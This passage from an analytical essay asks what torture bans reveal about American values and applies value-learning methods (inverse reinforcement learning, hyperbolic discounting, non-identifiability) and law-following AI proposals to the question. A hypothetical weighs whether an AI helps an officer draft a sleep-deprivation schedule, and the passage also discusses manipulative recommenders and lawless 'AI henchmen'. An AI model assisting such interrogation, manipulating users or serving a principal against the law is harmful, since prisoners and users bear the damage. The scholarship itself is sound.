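Hathaway's figures also show that a learner can treat a commitment as good evidence of a value even if it doesn't change anyone's conduct. Among reasonably democratic countries, 42 per cent of those with the best torture score had accepted Article 21 of the Convention, which covers complaints by other governments, but only 2 per cent of those with the worst score had. Yet across all countries, those that accepted it did no better than expected once Hathaway allowed for their other characteristics. Article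 21 seems to attract countries that already treat prisoners well.

### Comparing like with like

Hathaway could not rule out that bad records led governments to ratify. Similarly, people who vow to lose weight are probably heavier on average than people who don't, but not because of the vow. Later researchers tried to address this problem by comparing each member with a similar country outside the treaty. In *Estimating the Effects of Human Rights Treaties on State Behavior* (2010), Daniel Hill matched countries on characteristics he could measure and still found worse torture among the Convention's members.

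Yonatan Lupu's *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment* (2013) also accounted for governments' willingness to join treaties, which can differ even between governments that are otherwise similar. Lupu estimated this willingness from the treaties each government had joined, then compared members of the Convention with non-members that had been about as likely to join. He found no significant effect on torture in either direction. Both men found that the UN treaty on discrimination against women had improved women's rights, so their methods can detect an effect.

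A treaty could work in some countries and fail in others, and still have an average effect close to zero. Beth Simmons argues in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) that treaties work mainly through people inside a country, who cite them in court and in political campaigns. These people need a reason to make the effort and some chance of succeeding. In a stable democracy, most people's rights are already fairly secure, and in a stable dictatorship the courts are unlikely to defy the ruler. Simmons found that ratifying the Convention reduced torture in countries between these extremes, which had some experience of democracy and working courts.

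Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2007), in *Justice Lost!*, describe growing evidence that human rights law works best in stable or consolidating democracies, or where civil society is strong. They therefore disagree with Simmons about its effect in stable democracies, but share her doubts about its effect on the worst abusers. Hollyer and Rosendorff (2012) also describe the effect of human rights treaties in autocracies as small at best.

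The disagreement matters for the United States, which had long been a stable democracy when it ratified the Convention in 1994. On Simmons's account, Americans had little reason to organise around the Convention then, because few expected their government to torture anyone and US courts could not apply the treaty directly. When the CIA began torturing prisoners, those with the strongest reason to invoke the Convention were foreigners in secret jails, who could not campaign or sue.

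### Stricter monitors and hidden improvement

Most of this research relies on scores that scholars derive from the annual reports of the State Department and Amnesty International. Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, argues that these organisations now look harder for abuse, look in more places, and count more acts as abuse.

Suppose a country's police torture 100 people in 1985 and monitors find out about 20 of them. The country ratifies the Convention in 1995. In 2005 the police torture 50 people, but monitors now find out about 40. Someone relying only on the reports would conclude that torture had doubled, when it had halved.

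Fuller reporting can make torture seem more frequent, as it may have in Guatemala. Security forces there often made opponents disappear in the 1960s and 1970s, but Amnesty International concentrated on political prisoners and did not document the disappearances until 1976. The torture section of the State Department's reports on Guatemala grew much longer between 1981 and 2001. Scholars using the reports rated torture there as more frequent in 2001 than in 1991, and Fariss points out that the added detail could explain the difference.

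Courts have also raised their standards. In 1978, the European Court of Human Rights declined to call the British methods in Northern Ireland torture. In a 1999 case against France, it said it might in future classify as torture some acts it had once called inhuman and degrading.

To correct for this, Fariss estimates a country's respect for its people's physical safety from several imperfect sources. Some are scores based on annual reports, and others are records of mass killings and similar events, which researchers update when new information appears. Earlier models assumed that a given score meant the same thing in every year. Fariss allows the standard behind the annual scores to change and uses the records of killings as a fixed baseline. His estimates for 1949 to 2010 show that respect for human rights improved. In these estimates, countries that ratified the Convention also have better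 records than those that did not, which reverses the earlier result. Fariss (2017), in *The Changing Standard of Accountability and the Positive Relationship between Human Rights*, reports the same pattern for UN human rights treaties more generally, using various measures and models.

This is a serious challenge to the earlier studies, though Hathaway had some protection against it. She controlled for a steady trend over time, which would remove the bias if monitors had grown stricter at an even pace everywhere, but not if they had done so in bursts or mainly towards certain countries. She also considered whether ratification itself attracts closer scrutiny, but found that the State Department's reports were usually less critical of a country for a short time after it ratified.

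Fariss's correction has a weakness that matters particularly for torture. His baseline consists of killings, and his measure combines torture with executions, disappearances and political imprisonment. If a government stopped massacring people but kept torturing them as before, its flat torture scores would look like the result of stricter monitoring. The better record of ratifying countries also does not show that the treaty caused the improvement, since governments that were already reforming may have been more willing to join.

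### Constitutional bans

The results for constitutions are more discouraging, partly because researchers tried to address both problems at once. In *The Failure of Constitutional Torture Prohibitions*, Chilton and Versteeg (2015) used newer data that correct for biases in earlier measures of torture. They also adapted Lupu's method, estimating which constitutional rights each country was inclined to adopt and comparing countries with similar inclinations.

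Constitutions in 84 per cent of countries ban torture. Many of these countries adopted the ban in the past few decades, so researchers can compare their records before and after. Using unadjusted figures, Chilton and Versteeg report in a summary of their work that countries with a ban torture more than countries without one, and that torture does not decline after a country adopts a ban. In their more careful analysis, they ran dozens of models, and the estimated effect of a ban was small in all of them and never statistically significant.

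The estimates are small. When data are too noisy to reveal a large effect, estimates usually vary widely from one model to the next, so estimates that stay close to zero are better evidence that a constitutional ban does little on average. A ban might still help in countries whose judges will throw out a forced confession, but a worldwide average would not show that.

### What happens when people learn about the law

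A ban might also work by reducing public support for torture. If people think worse of torture once they know it is illegal, they may vote against politicians who propose it. Geoffrey Wallace tested part of this idea in *International Law and Public Attitudes Toward Torture* (2013). From a sample of the American public, he randomly selected some people to read about an international agreement against torture, then asked everyone the same question. He reported that people who read about the agreement were less supportive of torture than people who did not.

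Chilton and Versteeg found no clear effect in a similar experiment with 2,159 American adults. They ran it in October 2014, two months before the Senate Intelligence Committee published its study.

| What respondents learned | Support for torture | Difference from control group | Approximate 95% range for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the law (control group) | 51.1% | – | – |
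| International law forbids it | 49.2% | −1.9 points | −8 to +4 |
| The Constitution forbids it | 46.5% | −4.6 points | −11 to +1 |
| Both forbid it | 50.2% | −0.9 points | −7 to +5 |

None of the differences from the control group is statistically significant. The ranges in the last column assume four equal groups of about 540 people each. With groups that size, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to six points.

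Judging by the last row, luck probably explains a good part of the 4.6-point fall for the Constitution. If learning about the Constitution really put people off torture, learning about international law as well should not have brought them back. But the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true fall of 4.6 points, Chilton and Versteeg would have needed about 1,850 people in each group. The range for international law includes falls of up to eight points, so their result does not necessarily contradict Wallace's.

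Experiments like these measure the effect of being reminded of a ban rather than the effect of living under one. By 2014 Americans had heard politicians and lawyers argue about torture for a decade, and many people in the control group must already have known that it was illegal. If the law had shaped their opinions years earlier, it would have done so in all four groups, and the experiment could not detect the effect. A ban can also work without persuading voters, as long as interrogators fear prosecution. Still, half of the people who had just read that both kinds of law forbid torture supported it, so ignorance of the law cannot explain most of the support.

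### Why researchers find no effect

A study may find no significant effect because bans do nothing, because the scores are too poor to show what bans do, or because countries adopt bans when they have a serious torture problem. These explanations have different implications for a value learner.

If a ban reduced torture but monitors missed the decline, the finding of no effect is a mistake and gives a learner no reason to doubt the ban. Fariss's work makes this a plausible explanation for the results on the Convention. It is less plausible for constitutional bans, because Chilton and Versteeg corrected for bias in the measures and still found no effect.

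If the countries that most need bans are the ones that adopt them, a poor record afterwards could even be a sign of sincerity. Like Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast, they may have bound themselves because they did not trust themselves. New democracies may join treaties to lock in liberal policies, and Hathaway's figures on torture slightly support this. Newer democracies had ratified the Convention in 30 per cent of the years she examined, compared with 23 per cent for established ones. But she found no consistent difference across the other treaties, and these figures are not adjusted for other differences between the two groups.

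This explanation doesn't fit the United States in 1994, because the government believed that it already complied. It fits the laws of 2005 and 2015 much better, since Congress passed both after Americans had tortured prisoners. It's hard to say whether those laws changed anything. The CIA went on using some of its techniques for almost two years after the 2005 law, and Obama banned them by executive order more than six years before the 2015 law.

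If bans have no effect, the reason still matters for learning a society's values. A government that cannot control its police has an excuse. The American government had no such excuse in 2002, because the CIA's interrogators followed written rules, reported to headquarters and stopped when told to. When a government has this much control and tortures people anyway, the failure of its ban is stronger evidence against its sincerity than the same failure would be in a country with a disorderly police force.

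None of these comparisons would show an effect that treaties had on all countries alike. Hathaway suggests that human rights treaties may have improved conduct everywhere, including in countries that never joined. If torture became harder for all governments to defend, members and non-members would improve together, and the difference between them would stay near zero. The worldwide improvement that Fariss reports is consistent with this, but it could have many other causes.

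A ban can also change how a government tortures without stopping it. The CIA asked the Justice Department for approval in July 2002 because its officers feared breaking the torture statute, and the approval limited what they could do. A yearly score from 1 to 5 is too crude to record such limits. Without the statute, the agency might have waterboarded more than a handful of prisoners, or it might have done much the same with less legal documentation.

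## How a value learner can weigh law, conduct and opinion

The United States ratified a ban on torture, its officials tortured prisoners and denied it, and most Americans told pollsters during Bush's presidency that they opposed torture. A value learner has to combine the law, the conduct and the opinion into one estimate of what Americans value. The usual method is inverse planning, in which the learner assumes a rule by which people turn values into choices, then infers their values from their choices.

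### Working backwards from choices

The most common rule makes better options more likely without making them certain. If U(a) is the value of option a to the person choosing, then

chance of choosing a ∝ e^(α × U(a))

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and α measures how reliably the person picks what he values most. Suppose tea is worth 1 unit more than coffee to a shopper. If α is 0, he picks at random. If α is 1, he picks tea 73 per cent of the time, and if α is 3, 95 per cent.

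The learner applies the rule in reverse, inferring values from choices. If the shopper buys tea on 73 days out of 100 and α is 1, then tea must be worth about 1 unit more to him than the alternative. If α is 2, the same purchases imply a gap of only about half a unit. Observing more purchases won't settle which is right, because how often he buys tea depends only on the product of α and the gap.

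Computer scientists call the problem of inferring goals from behaviour inverse reinforcement learning. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts an early result by Abbeel and Ng, who showed that a system can learn to copy an expert's behaviour without identifying the expert's goals. A system could likewise learn to predict when the United States would torture prisoners without determining whether Americans value the ban.

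The rule also treats every mistake as random. A smoker who buys a packet each morning and wishes he didn't is making the same mistake every day. A learner that expects random mistakes will grow more confident with each packet that he values smoking. *Human irrationality* (2021) argues that wrongly assuming people are rational can leave a learner worse off than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its starting beliefs. But if the learner correctly models how people go wrong, their mistakes give it extra information about what they want.

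### A learner that allows for temptation

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a learner that allows for one systematic mistake, abandoning one's own plans. Their agents discount the future hyperbolically, so a reward that is d steps away counts for only

1 / (1 + k × d)

of its full value, where k measures impatience. Take k as 1 and count in days. A promise of $100 in 30 days is worth 100/31, or about $3.23, today, while $110 in 31 days is worth 110/32, or about $3.44. The person plans to wait for the larger sum. On day 30, he can have $100 at once or $110 tomorrow, which is now worth $55 to him, and he takes the $100.

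An agent that plans several steps ahead values an action a in situation s, at a delay of d, as

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + k × d) + expected EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

where s′ is the next situation and a′ is what the agent expects to choose there. It then picks an action by the exponential rule. A naive agent predicts a′ by assuming that its later self will weigh the options as it does now, at a delay of d + 1. A sophisticated agent sets the delay to 0 when it predicts a′, because it knows that whatever is close by then will feel immediate.

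Evans and colleagues put such agents on a small grid of streets with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. Alice, who is naive, sets out for the cafe by the shortest route but goes into a donut shop on the way. Beth, who is sophisticated and has similar tastes, foresees that she would do the same and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

To work out what an agent values, the learner considers many possible agents. Each is a combination of utilities, beliefs, impatience, noise and a type, which says whether the agent discounts and, if so, whether it is naive or sophisticated. The learner then applies Bayes' rule:

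P(agent | choices) ∝ P(choices | agent) × P(agent)

The value learner estimates values and biases jointly, so a conclusion about one limits what it can conclude about the other. If Alice is naive, for example, the cafe must be worth more to her than the donut, or she would not have set out for it. But it can't be worth much more, or she would have walked past the donut shop.

In one example, an agent went to the donut shop twice and took the long way to the cafe on a third trip. A learner that did not model time inconsistency concluded that the agent preferred donuts and treated the detour as noise. Evans and colleagues' learner, which did model it, gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the cafe, and this rose when they lowered the prior probability of very noisy choices. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54 per cent also thought the agent preferred the cafe.

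These numbers are weak evidence, since a probability of 0.59 is not far from a coin toss and a 54 to 46 split among 50 people could easily be luck. But the example does show that a learner need not side with whatever an agent does most often, because one informative choice can outweigh two uninformative ones. Years of torture by the United States would therefore not automatically outweigh one treaty.

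False beliefs complicate the inference. When people were unsure whether the agent knew which shops were open, they attributed its route to ignorance or an ordinary preference more often than to temptation, and the model ranked the explanations similarly. The American case is also ambiguous, because the officials who approved torture may have been misinformed about whether it worked. A learner that allowed for fear but not for misinformation would attribute the effects of both to fear.

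### What a detour reveals

Beth's detour is informative because few combinations of values and expectations explain it. If she preferred donuts, she would go to the nearest donut shop. If she preferred the cafe and trusted herself, she would take the short route. Walking further makes sense if she prefers the cafe but expects to give in on the way. The detour is even evidence of how strongly she prefers the cafe, since with a strong enough preference she could walk past the donuts without giving in. Other explanations are still possible. For example, she might enjoy long walks, or she might have been heading for the noodle shop without knowing it had closed.

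Article 2(2) of the Convention, which rules out emergencies as a justification for torture, looks like Beth's detour. It suggests that the drafters objected to torture and expected some temptation to use it. But Beth's route is informative only because it is longer, and for a country that believed it already complied, accepting the ban would have seemed to require little extra, so its acceptance reveals less about its values.

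A gym membership may be a better comparison. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) imagine an agent that can lose 1 unit by joining a gym, then lose 16 by exercising, then gain 30 from the benefits. With k set to 1, a gain or loss t steps away is divided by 1 + t, so the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, and the agent prefers it to staying at home. Once the agent has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and it would rather go home. A resolute agent exercises anyway. A naive agent joins and then goes home, while a sophisticated agent foresees this and never joins.

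The American record looks like that of a naive agent, one that doesn't foresee its own lapses. The United States ratified the Convention against Torture in 1994 and broke it in 2002. If so, it opposed torture when it ratified but misjudged how it would behave later. This also fits its choice of weak enforcement, since a country that opposed torture and foresaw its lapses would have wanted a court able to stop an interrogation. But a country that ratified because doing so required little of it, and never meant to comply, would leave the same record.

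The comparison with a single agent also fails in other ways. Beth walks the extra distance and eats the lunch herself, whereas the senators who ratified the Convention were not the officials who later faced the temptation, and prisoners suffered the consequences. Beth's route also keeps her away from the donuts, while a treaty leaves officials physically able to torture.

Hyperbolic discounting is also a poor model of what happened after the attacks. Donuts tempt Alice because they are close. In 2002, the officials said they wanted to prevent a future attack, which an impatient person would care about less. Designers could model fear or anger instead of impatience, but they would have to specify how each emotion distorts choices, and the experiment on Americans soon after the attacks found that the two emotions changed people's responses in different directions.

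### Why conduct cannot separate a lapse from a change

Suppose the learner had perfect evidence and knew what the United States would do in every possible situation. It still could not deduce what Americans value, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove. They divide an agent into a reward function R, which represents what it values, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all its biases. The behaviour, π, is the result of applying the planner to the reward:

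p(R) = π

The learner sees only π, and many pairs of p and R produce it, much as 3 × 4 and 2 × 6 both make 12. Every possible reward function fits, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour. If a sensible pair (p, R) fits, so does (−p, −R), an agent that wants the opposite of everything and always chooses what is worst by its own standards. A learner could describe the smoker as a man who wants good health but gives in to cravings, or as one who wants to ruin his health but plans so badly that he keeps trying to give up cigarettes.

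When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often choose the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Some of the simplest pairs by this measure are absurd, such as an agent that values nothing and happens to behave as it does, or one that values only doing exactly what it does. The reversed pair (−p, −R) is about as simple as the sensible pair it reverses, so choosing the simplest pair can't reliably distinguish a set of values from its opposite.

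They also conjecture that a sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify in detail which human habits are mistakes. This is the least secure part of the paper. An accurate account of the human mind could be very long and still be the shortest program that produces human behaviour, just as complicated laws of physics may be the simplest explanation of what physicists observe. In that case, preferring simplicity would lead the learner to the right answer.

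But even if that objection succeeds, it doesn't help much with torture, because the competing explanations there are all sensible and about equally simple.

| Reading | What the country valued | How well it acted on its values |
|---|---|---|
| Held | Not torturing, throughout | Well in calm, badly under threat |
| Shallow | Security and a good reputation, throughout | Well, throughout |
| Changed | Not torturing until 2001, then security above all | Well, throughout |

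Both readings need one exception, starting on the same day. The reading that the society's values held puts this exception in the planner, while the reading that they changed puts it in the values.

Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a similar pair of explanations in an appendix on manipulation. If an AI system alters a person's behaviour with drugs or coercive brain surgery, one can describe him afterwards as rationally pursuing a new goal, or as keeping his old goal while something else controls what he does. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann expect any reasonable observer to think the new goal very unlikely to be the person's real one. That is easy to accept for brain surgery, which gives the patient no reason to want anything new, but harder for September 11, because a large attack does give people a reason to care more about security.

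The result still applies if a learner studies law instead of conduct, because behaviour in this argument includes everything people do. A vote to ratify a treaty, an answer to a pollster and a later expression of regret are all part of π. Each is evidence of values only if the learner assumes something about how people vote, answer pollsters and express regret.

Researchers have since made progress by making stronger assumptions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes a way to find every reward function consistent with the behaviour of several imperfect people, given an upper limit on how far each person falls short of the best behaviour. For torture, a designer might assume that the senators of 1990 came close to acting on the country's values and that the CIA's officials in 2002 may have fallen far short. The learner would then favour the ban,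 but it would favour the programme if the designer reversed the limits.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers agents that are still working out how to act well. From their behaviour, a learner can generally infer only which action they prefer in each situation, not how they rank the others. Under stronger assumptions it can infer more, but its accuracy depends on how often the agents visit each situation. The United States has faced one attack on the scale of September 11 since it joined the Convention, so a learner has very little evidence about the situations where it needs evidence most.

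A learner may be unable to infer someone's values even if it knows the exact form of his bias. Skalse and Abate prove that if someone discounts hyperbolically, and the learner knows how he discounts, unlimited observation of his behaviour generally still leaves his rewards too uncertain to work out what he should do under consistent discounting. This holds in nearly all environments with an end point. The restaurant example probably avoids the problem because it assumes that only the restaurants have value, which rules out most of the alternatives in advance, but nobody can make such a narrow assumption about a country's values.

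### Trusting the calm self

A value learner needs some beliefs about values or rationality that it cannot get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these beliefs normative assumptions. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives examples, including that moral values matter more than tastes and that a learner should remove a person's unconscious prejudices and fears before acting on that person's preferences. A rule that the learner should trust what Americans decided when calm is also a normative assumption.

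People make such assumptions all the time and usually agree on them, which is why a stranger can tell that Alice gave in to temptation. But Americans disagree about 2001, as Posner and Vermeule's dispute with their critics shows. A learner that took its assumption from the public would first have to choose a side in that dispute.

The economic definition of rationality does not favour the earlier self over the later one. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, point out that economists call an agent rational if it can rank all its options without contradiction and chooses the one it ranks highest. Someone whose ranking changes between Monday and Tuesday can meet this standard on both days, just as two people can disagree without either being irrational. Skalse and Abate likewise say there is no unambiguous answer to whether their gym member's best policy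 is to exercise or go home. Anyone who calls the CIA programme a lapse is therefore already favouring the earlier self.

Some researchers give priority to a person's later views. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes judging a course of events by whether the person still supports it at the end, and concedes that the details "encode substantive normative commitments". For the CIA programme, this standard might give the polls of December 2014, which mostly favoured the agency's methods, more authority than the Senate's 1990 vote. Supporters of the ban would probably object that the public had been listening to politicians defend the programme for years. That objection needs another normative assumption, about which influences on opinion are legitimate.

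In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compare eight rules for deciding whose preferences count when a person changes, and find faults in all of them. They imagine Bob, who does not want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories but would want to see them constantly if he came to believe them. A system that always serves the preferences Bob had when he started using it protects him if he started before he became a believer. If he started afterwards, it keeps showing him conspiracy theories. Similarly, a learner that trusted the earliest American opinion in its records would support the ban if those records began in 1990, but would support torture if they began with the polls of June 2009.

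Carroll and colleagues also observe that one can retell Bob's story with the same mathematics so that the change in him seems welcome. We therefore can't tell from the mathematics which version of a person to trust. Calmness is a more promising guide than coming first, because it gives a reason to prefer one version. But it doesn't always favour the ban, since calm majorities supported torture after 2009.

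Some critics doubt that there is a fixed set of values to recover. *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that a choice may express a deep commitment, a passing whim, conformity, a misunderstanding or a strategy, and argues that treating human values as a utility function is itself a normative commitment. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) explains conduct by learned norms and context, so that what looks like a preference is a person's most likely response in a particular setting. On this theory, Americans in 1994 and 2002 may have been responding to different settings, and it would be a mistake to ask whether the value was held or changed. That seems too strong for torture. Officials went to great trouble to argue that they were obeying the old rule, which suggests that the rule still mattered in the new setting, if only as a threat.

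Learning biases along with values also carries a practical risk. Gorman and Armstrong simulated video recommendation systems with different information about their users. A system with information about both what users liked and which tricks worked on them got them to finish about 77 per cent of its videos, but left them worse off than if they had done something else. A system that chose what each user would like best got them to finish only about 46 per cent, but left them better off. A learner with an exact model of how fear changes Americans' views on torture would also have the information needed to change those views.

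### A worked example with invented numbers

The arithmetic is simple once designers have chosen their assumptions. All the probabilities in this example are invented to illustrate the method. The learner starts by giving the three readings equal probability. It then assigns a probability to each piece of evidence, assuming each reading in turn is true.

| | Held | Shallow | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
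| Ratification of the Convention | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Torture after the attacks | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Official denial of torture | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Majority opposed to torture in polls | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Product of the four | 0.1008 | 0.0576 | 0.0420 |
| Final probability | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

The held and changed readings have the same figure for ratification because, on both, the country meant the ban when it adopted it. The learner multiplies the four figures in each column, then divides each product by the sum of the three products, which is 0.2004. When the evidence is added in order, the held reading has a probability of 0.17 after ratification and torture, 0.32 after denial, and 0.50 after the polls.

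The result depends on how easily a country that didn't care about torture would have ratified. If ratification was easy, and the figure for the shallow reading is also 0.8, the final probabilities are 0.39 for held, 0.45 for shallow and 0.16 for changed. The shallow reading becomes the most probable once its figure passes 0.7. A learner would choose that figure by looking for signs of a serious commitment, such as outside enforcement.

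The identifiability problem enters through the figure of 0.2 for torture, which is the probability that a country that truly held the value would still torture prisoners after such an attack. This figure is an assumption about how badly fear affects people, so it belongs to the planner, and no amount of American evidence can supply it alone. The held reading would end at a probability of 0.75 if the figure were 0.6, and at 0.20 if it were 0.05.

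Multiplying the figures also wrongly assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent under each reading. For instance, officials who had not tortured anyone would have had nothing to deny. The learner can deal with this by treating the figures for denial as the chance of denial given that torture has happened.

The connection between denial and the law is harder to handle, because officials who feared prosecution had a reason to deny torture whatever the country valued. If this made denial equally likely on all three readings, denial would not help the learner choose among them, and the final probabilities would be 0.32 for held, 0.28 for shallow and 0.40 for changed. In this example, the choice between a lapse and a change depends on whether officials denied torture out of shame or fear of prosecution.

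Repeated evidence can mislead a learner even more. The polls before 2009 mostly measured the same public following the same news. If the learner counted just three of them as independent, the probability of the held reading would rise from 0.50 to 0.81. The choice of years matters too. The polls from 2009 to 2016 mostly found more support than opposition. If the learner used those instead, and took the chance of such a result to be 0.3, 0.6 and 0.75 under the three readings, the changed reading would be the most likely at 0.49 and the held reading would fall to 0.17.

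The table also leaves out the times when Americans kept the rule, such as the many interrogations without torture. An AI system might undervalue this evidence even if the table included it. *NormGym* (2026) tested whether agents built on language models could learn a community's norms by taking part in it. The agents' beliefs improved most after they broke a norm themselves, less after they saw others break one, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. Human participants said they relied mainly on watching others, or on both watching and their own experience. Learning a norm by taking part is different from inferring a country's values from its history, but a learner with the same weakness would learn more from Abu Ghraib than from all the prisons where guards behaved properly.

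The result also depends on treating the country as one agent, even though different people produced each piece of evidence. If the learner instead uses the same invented figures to judge each group by its own behaviour, the polls alone give a probability of 0.52 that the public held the value throughout, 0.30 that its commitment was shallow and 0.19 that it changed. The learner would then lean slightly towards the first reading. For the officials who ran the programme, torture and denial together give 0.24, 0.48 and 0.28. Most likely, they never cared much about the ban, but the chance that they cared at some point is still slightly better than even.

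## Four rules for using commitments in an AI system's values

After estimating what Americans value, an AI system's designers still have to decide how the system should use the estimate, including whether anything can outweigh a ban on torture. Under strict priority, entrenched law always decides, and opinion counts only where no law settles the question. Under weighted evidence, law is one signal among several. Under a lower bound, law limits what the system will do, and other methods determine the remaining choices. Under extrapolation, the system does what people would endorse on reflection.

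One case shows how the four rules differ. A month after a large attack, an intelligence officer asks his agency's AI system to draft a schedule for keeping a foreign prisoner awake and standing for seven days in a jail abroad. He says that lives are at stake, and he attaches a secret Justice Department opinion that the schedule is lawful and a poll in which most people accept sleep deprivation. The case is easy under the 2015 statute, which restricts interrogators to the techniques listed in the Army manual, because the manual does not allow such a schedule. It is much harder under the law of 2002, when Congress had not yet imposed that restriction.

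### Strict priority

A system that follows strict priority ranks its sources and checks them in order until one settles the question. For the United States, a designer might put the Constitution first, treaties and statutes next, and public opinion last. This rule is attractive because polls cannot overrule a ban.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this rule. It proposes that AI agents serve the person who instructs them but refuse to break the law for that person. O'Keefe and colleagues care most about central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law, and do not want an agent to obey every law. They are open to letting an agent sometimes take an action that it thinks may be illegal. They also leave room for other constraints and for moral reasoning, so legal compliance in their proposal is closer to a lower bound on an agent's behavior.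 *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025), a critical evaluation, instead describes it as a "superordinate design objective".

In the officer's case, the Eighth Amendment does not apply, because no court has convicted the prisoner. The Convention and the torture statute forbid inflicting severe pain, so the answer depends on whether a week without sleep causes such pain. If the system judges that it does, it refuses despite the emergency. If it accepts the secret opinion, it may conclude that the law permits the schedule, and help. Or it may conclude that the law leaves the question open and turn to the officer's poll, which also favours helping. Whether the rule protects the prisoner therefore depends on how the system interprets "severe".

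### Law as weighted evidence

A system that treats law as evidence can discount it like any other evidence. It might give little weight to a treaty that a dictator signed under pressure, and more to a vote in which senators went against their own supporters.

John Nay, who proposed in 2022 that designers use law to align AI systems, offers a reason to give law more weight than polls. In a passage that O'Keefe and colleagues quote, he concedes that law reflects political power and aggregates human values imperfectly, but he still calls it "the most democratic encapsulation of the attitudes, norms and values of the governed". O'Keefe and colleagues add that the framers of the Constitution divided the legislature between bodies with different electorates so that a new law would need broad support. This argument is weaker for the Convention than for many laws because only the Senate voted on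 it. Nay's description also covers only the governed, which excludes the officer's prisoner.

An estimate of values is not yet a decision, because the system must also consider what happens if the estimate is wrong. Suppose it thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that Americans, on balance, reject the schedule. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) If they do reject it, helping does 10 units of harm by their standards. If they accept it, helping does G units of good, depending on how many lives the information might save. The system then helps when

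0.3 × G > 0.7 × 10

or when G is more than about 23. It would refuse to help with a routine interrogation worth 2 units. If the officer says that the prisoner knows of an attack that will kill thousands, and the system values stopping it at 100 units, it helps.

The system should discount the officer's claim, because the Senate Intelligence Committee's findings about the CIA's success claims give good reason for doubt. If it gives the claim a one-in-ten chance of being true, it counts 10 units instead of 100 and refuses. But the officer can always describe a bigger attack, and a large enough claim will overcome any fixed discount. Article 2(2) of the Convention prevents this by ruling out any emergency as a justification for torture. A learner could treat the article as evidence that people don't want officials to make such calculations, but other evidence could still outweigh it.

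### Law as a lower bound

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on legal alignment, which means designing AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods. Some researchers use the content of the law to limit what a system does. Others borrow lawyers' methods of interpretation so that a system can apply a vague instruction such as "respect privacy" to a new case. A third group uses legal relationships as models, such as the loyalty a trustee owes to the people he acts for.

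Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a "lower bound", necessary for safe and ethical AI but not sufficient, because law covers only a small part of what a community values. When the law permits something, strict priority treats that permission as decisive, while a lower bound treats it as removing only one reason to refuse. A system might decline to help someone write a cruel letter to a grieving widow, although the letter would be legal. It could also decline the officer's request, even if it believed his legal opinion.

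The case for using law as the bound rests mainly on how democracies make it. Legislators are supposed to work in public and answer to voters, and courts give reasons for their decisions. Kolt and colleagues argue that companies, by contrast, write most of the principles that now guide AI systems, with little public input. O'Keefe and colleagues add that law, unlike ethics, has largely agreed sources and established ways to settle disputes about its meaning.

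This argument gives the system a reason to distrust the officer's legal opinion. The Justice Department's lawyers wrote the opinions of 2002 and 2005 in secret, with no opponent to answer them, so those opinions had few of the features that make law legitimate. But agencies treat such opinions as binding, and a system that rejected one would be preferring its own interpretation to an elected government's. O'Keefe and colleagues quote the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who thinks law is legitimate only when its interpreter is "democratically appointed or subject to democratic critique". Political appointees signed the department's opinions, but secrecy shielded those opinions from critique. The AI system is not democratically appointed. It can still refuse without claiming to decide what the law means, much as a clerk can decline to type a document he thinks is criminal and leave any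 further decision to his superiors.

O'Keefe and colleagues' research agenda includes the open question of how an AI system should act when the law is uncertain. More than forty scholars met in August 2025 to work on that agenda. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises their ideas without claiming a consensus.

### Why refusal matters inside a government

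O'Keefe and colleagues worry most about AI agents that exercise government power. They call an agent an "AI henchman" if it is loyal to its principal and obeys the law only when breaking it would hurt the principal. Human officials have more reason to hesitate, because they can go to prison. Fear of the torture statute led the CIA to ask for legal approval in 2002, but an AI henchman would ask only if its principal was likely to get caught. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that an aspiring dictator needs soldiers, police and civil servants, some of whom may not cooperate, and that replacing them with AI henchmen would remove this obstacle.

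In one of their examples, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to stop a disrespectful prisoner's medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. He can sue the warden for violating his Eighth Amendment rights. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing, he might have nobody to sue, because the system is not a legal person and the state is immune. In a shorter article, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) call it essential to verify that AI agents will obey the law, even when told to break it, before entrusting them with government power.

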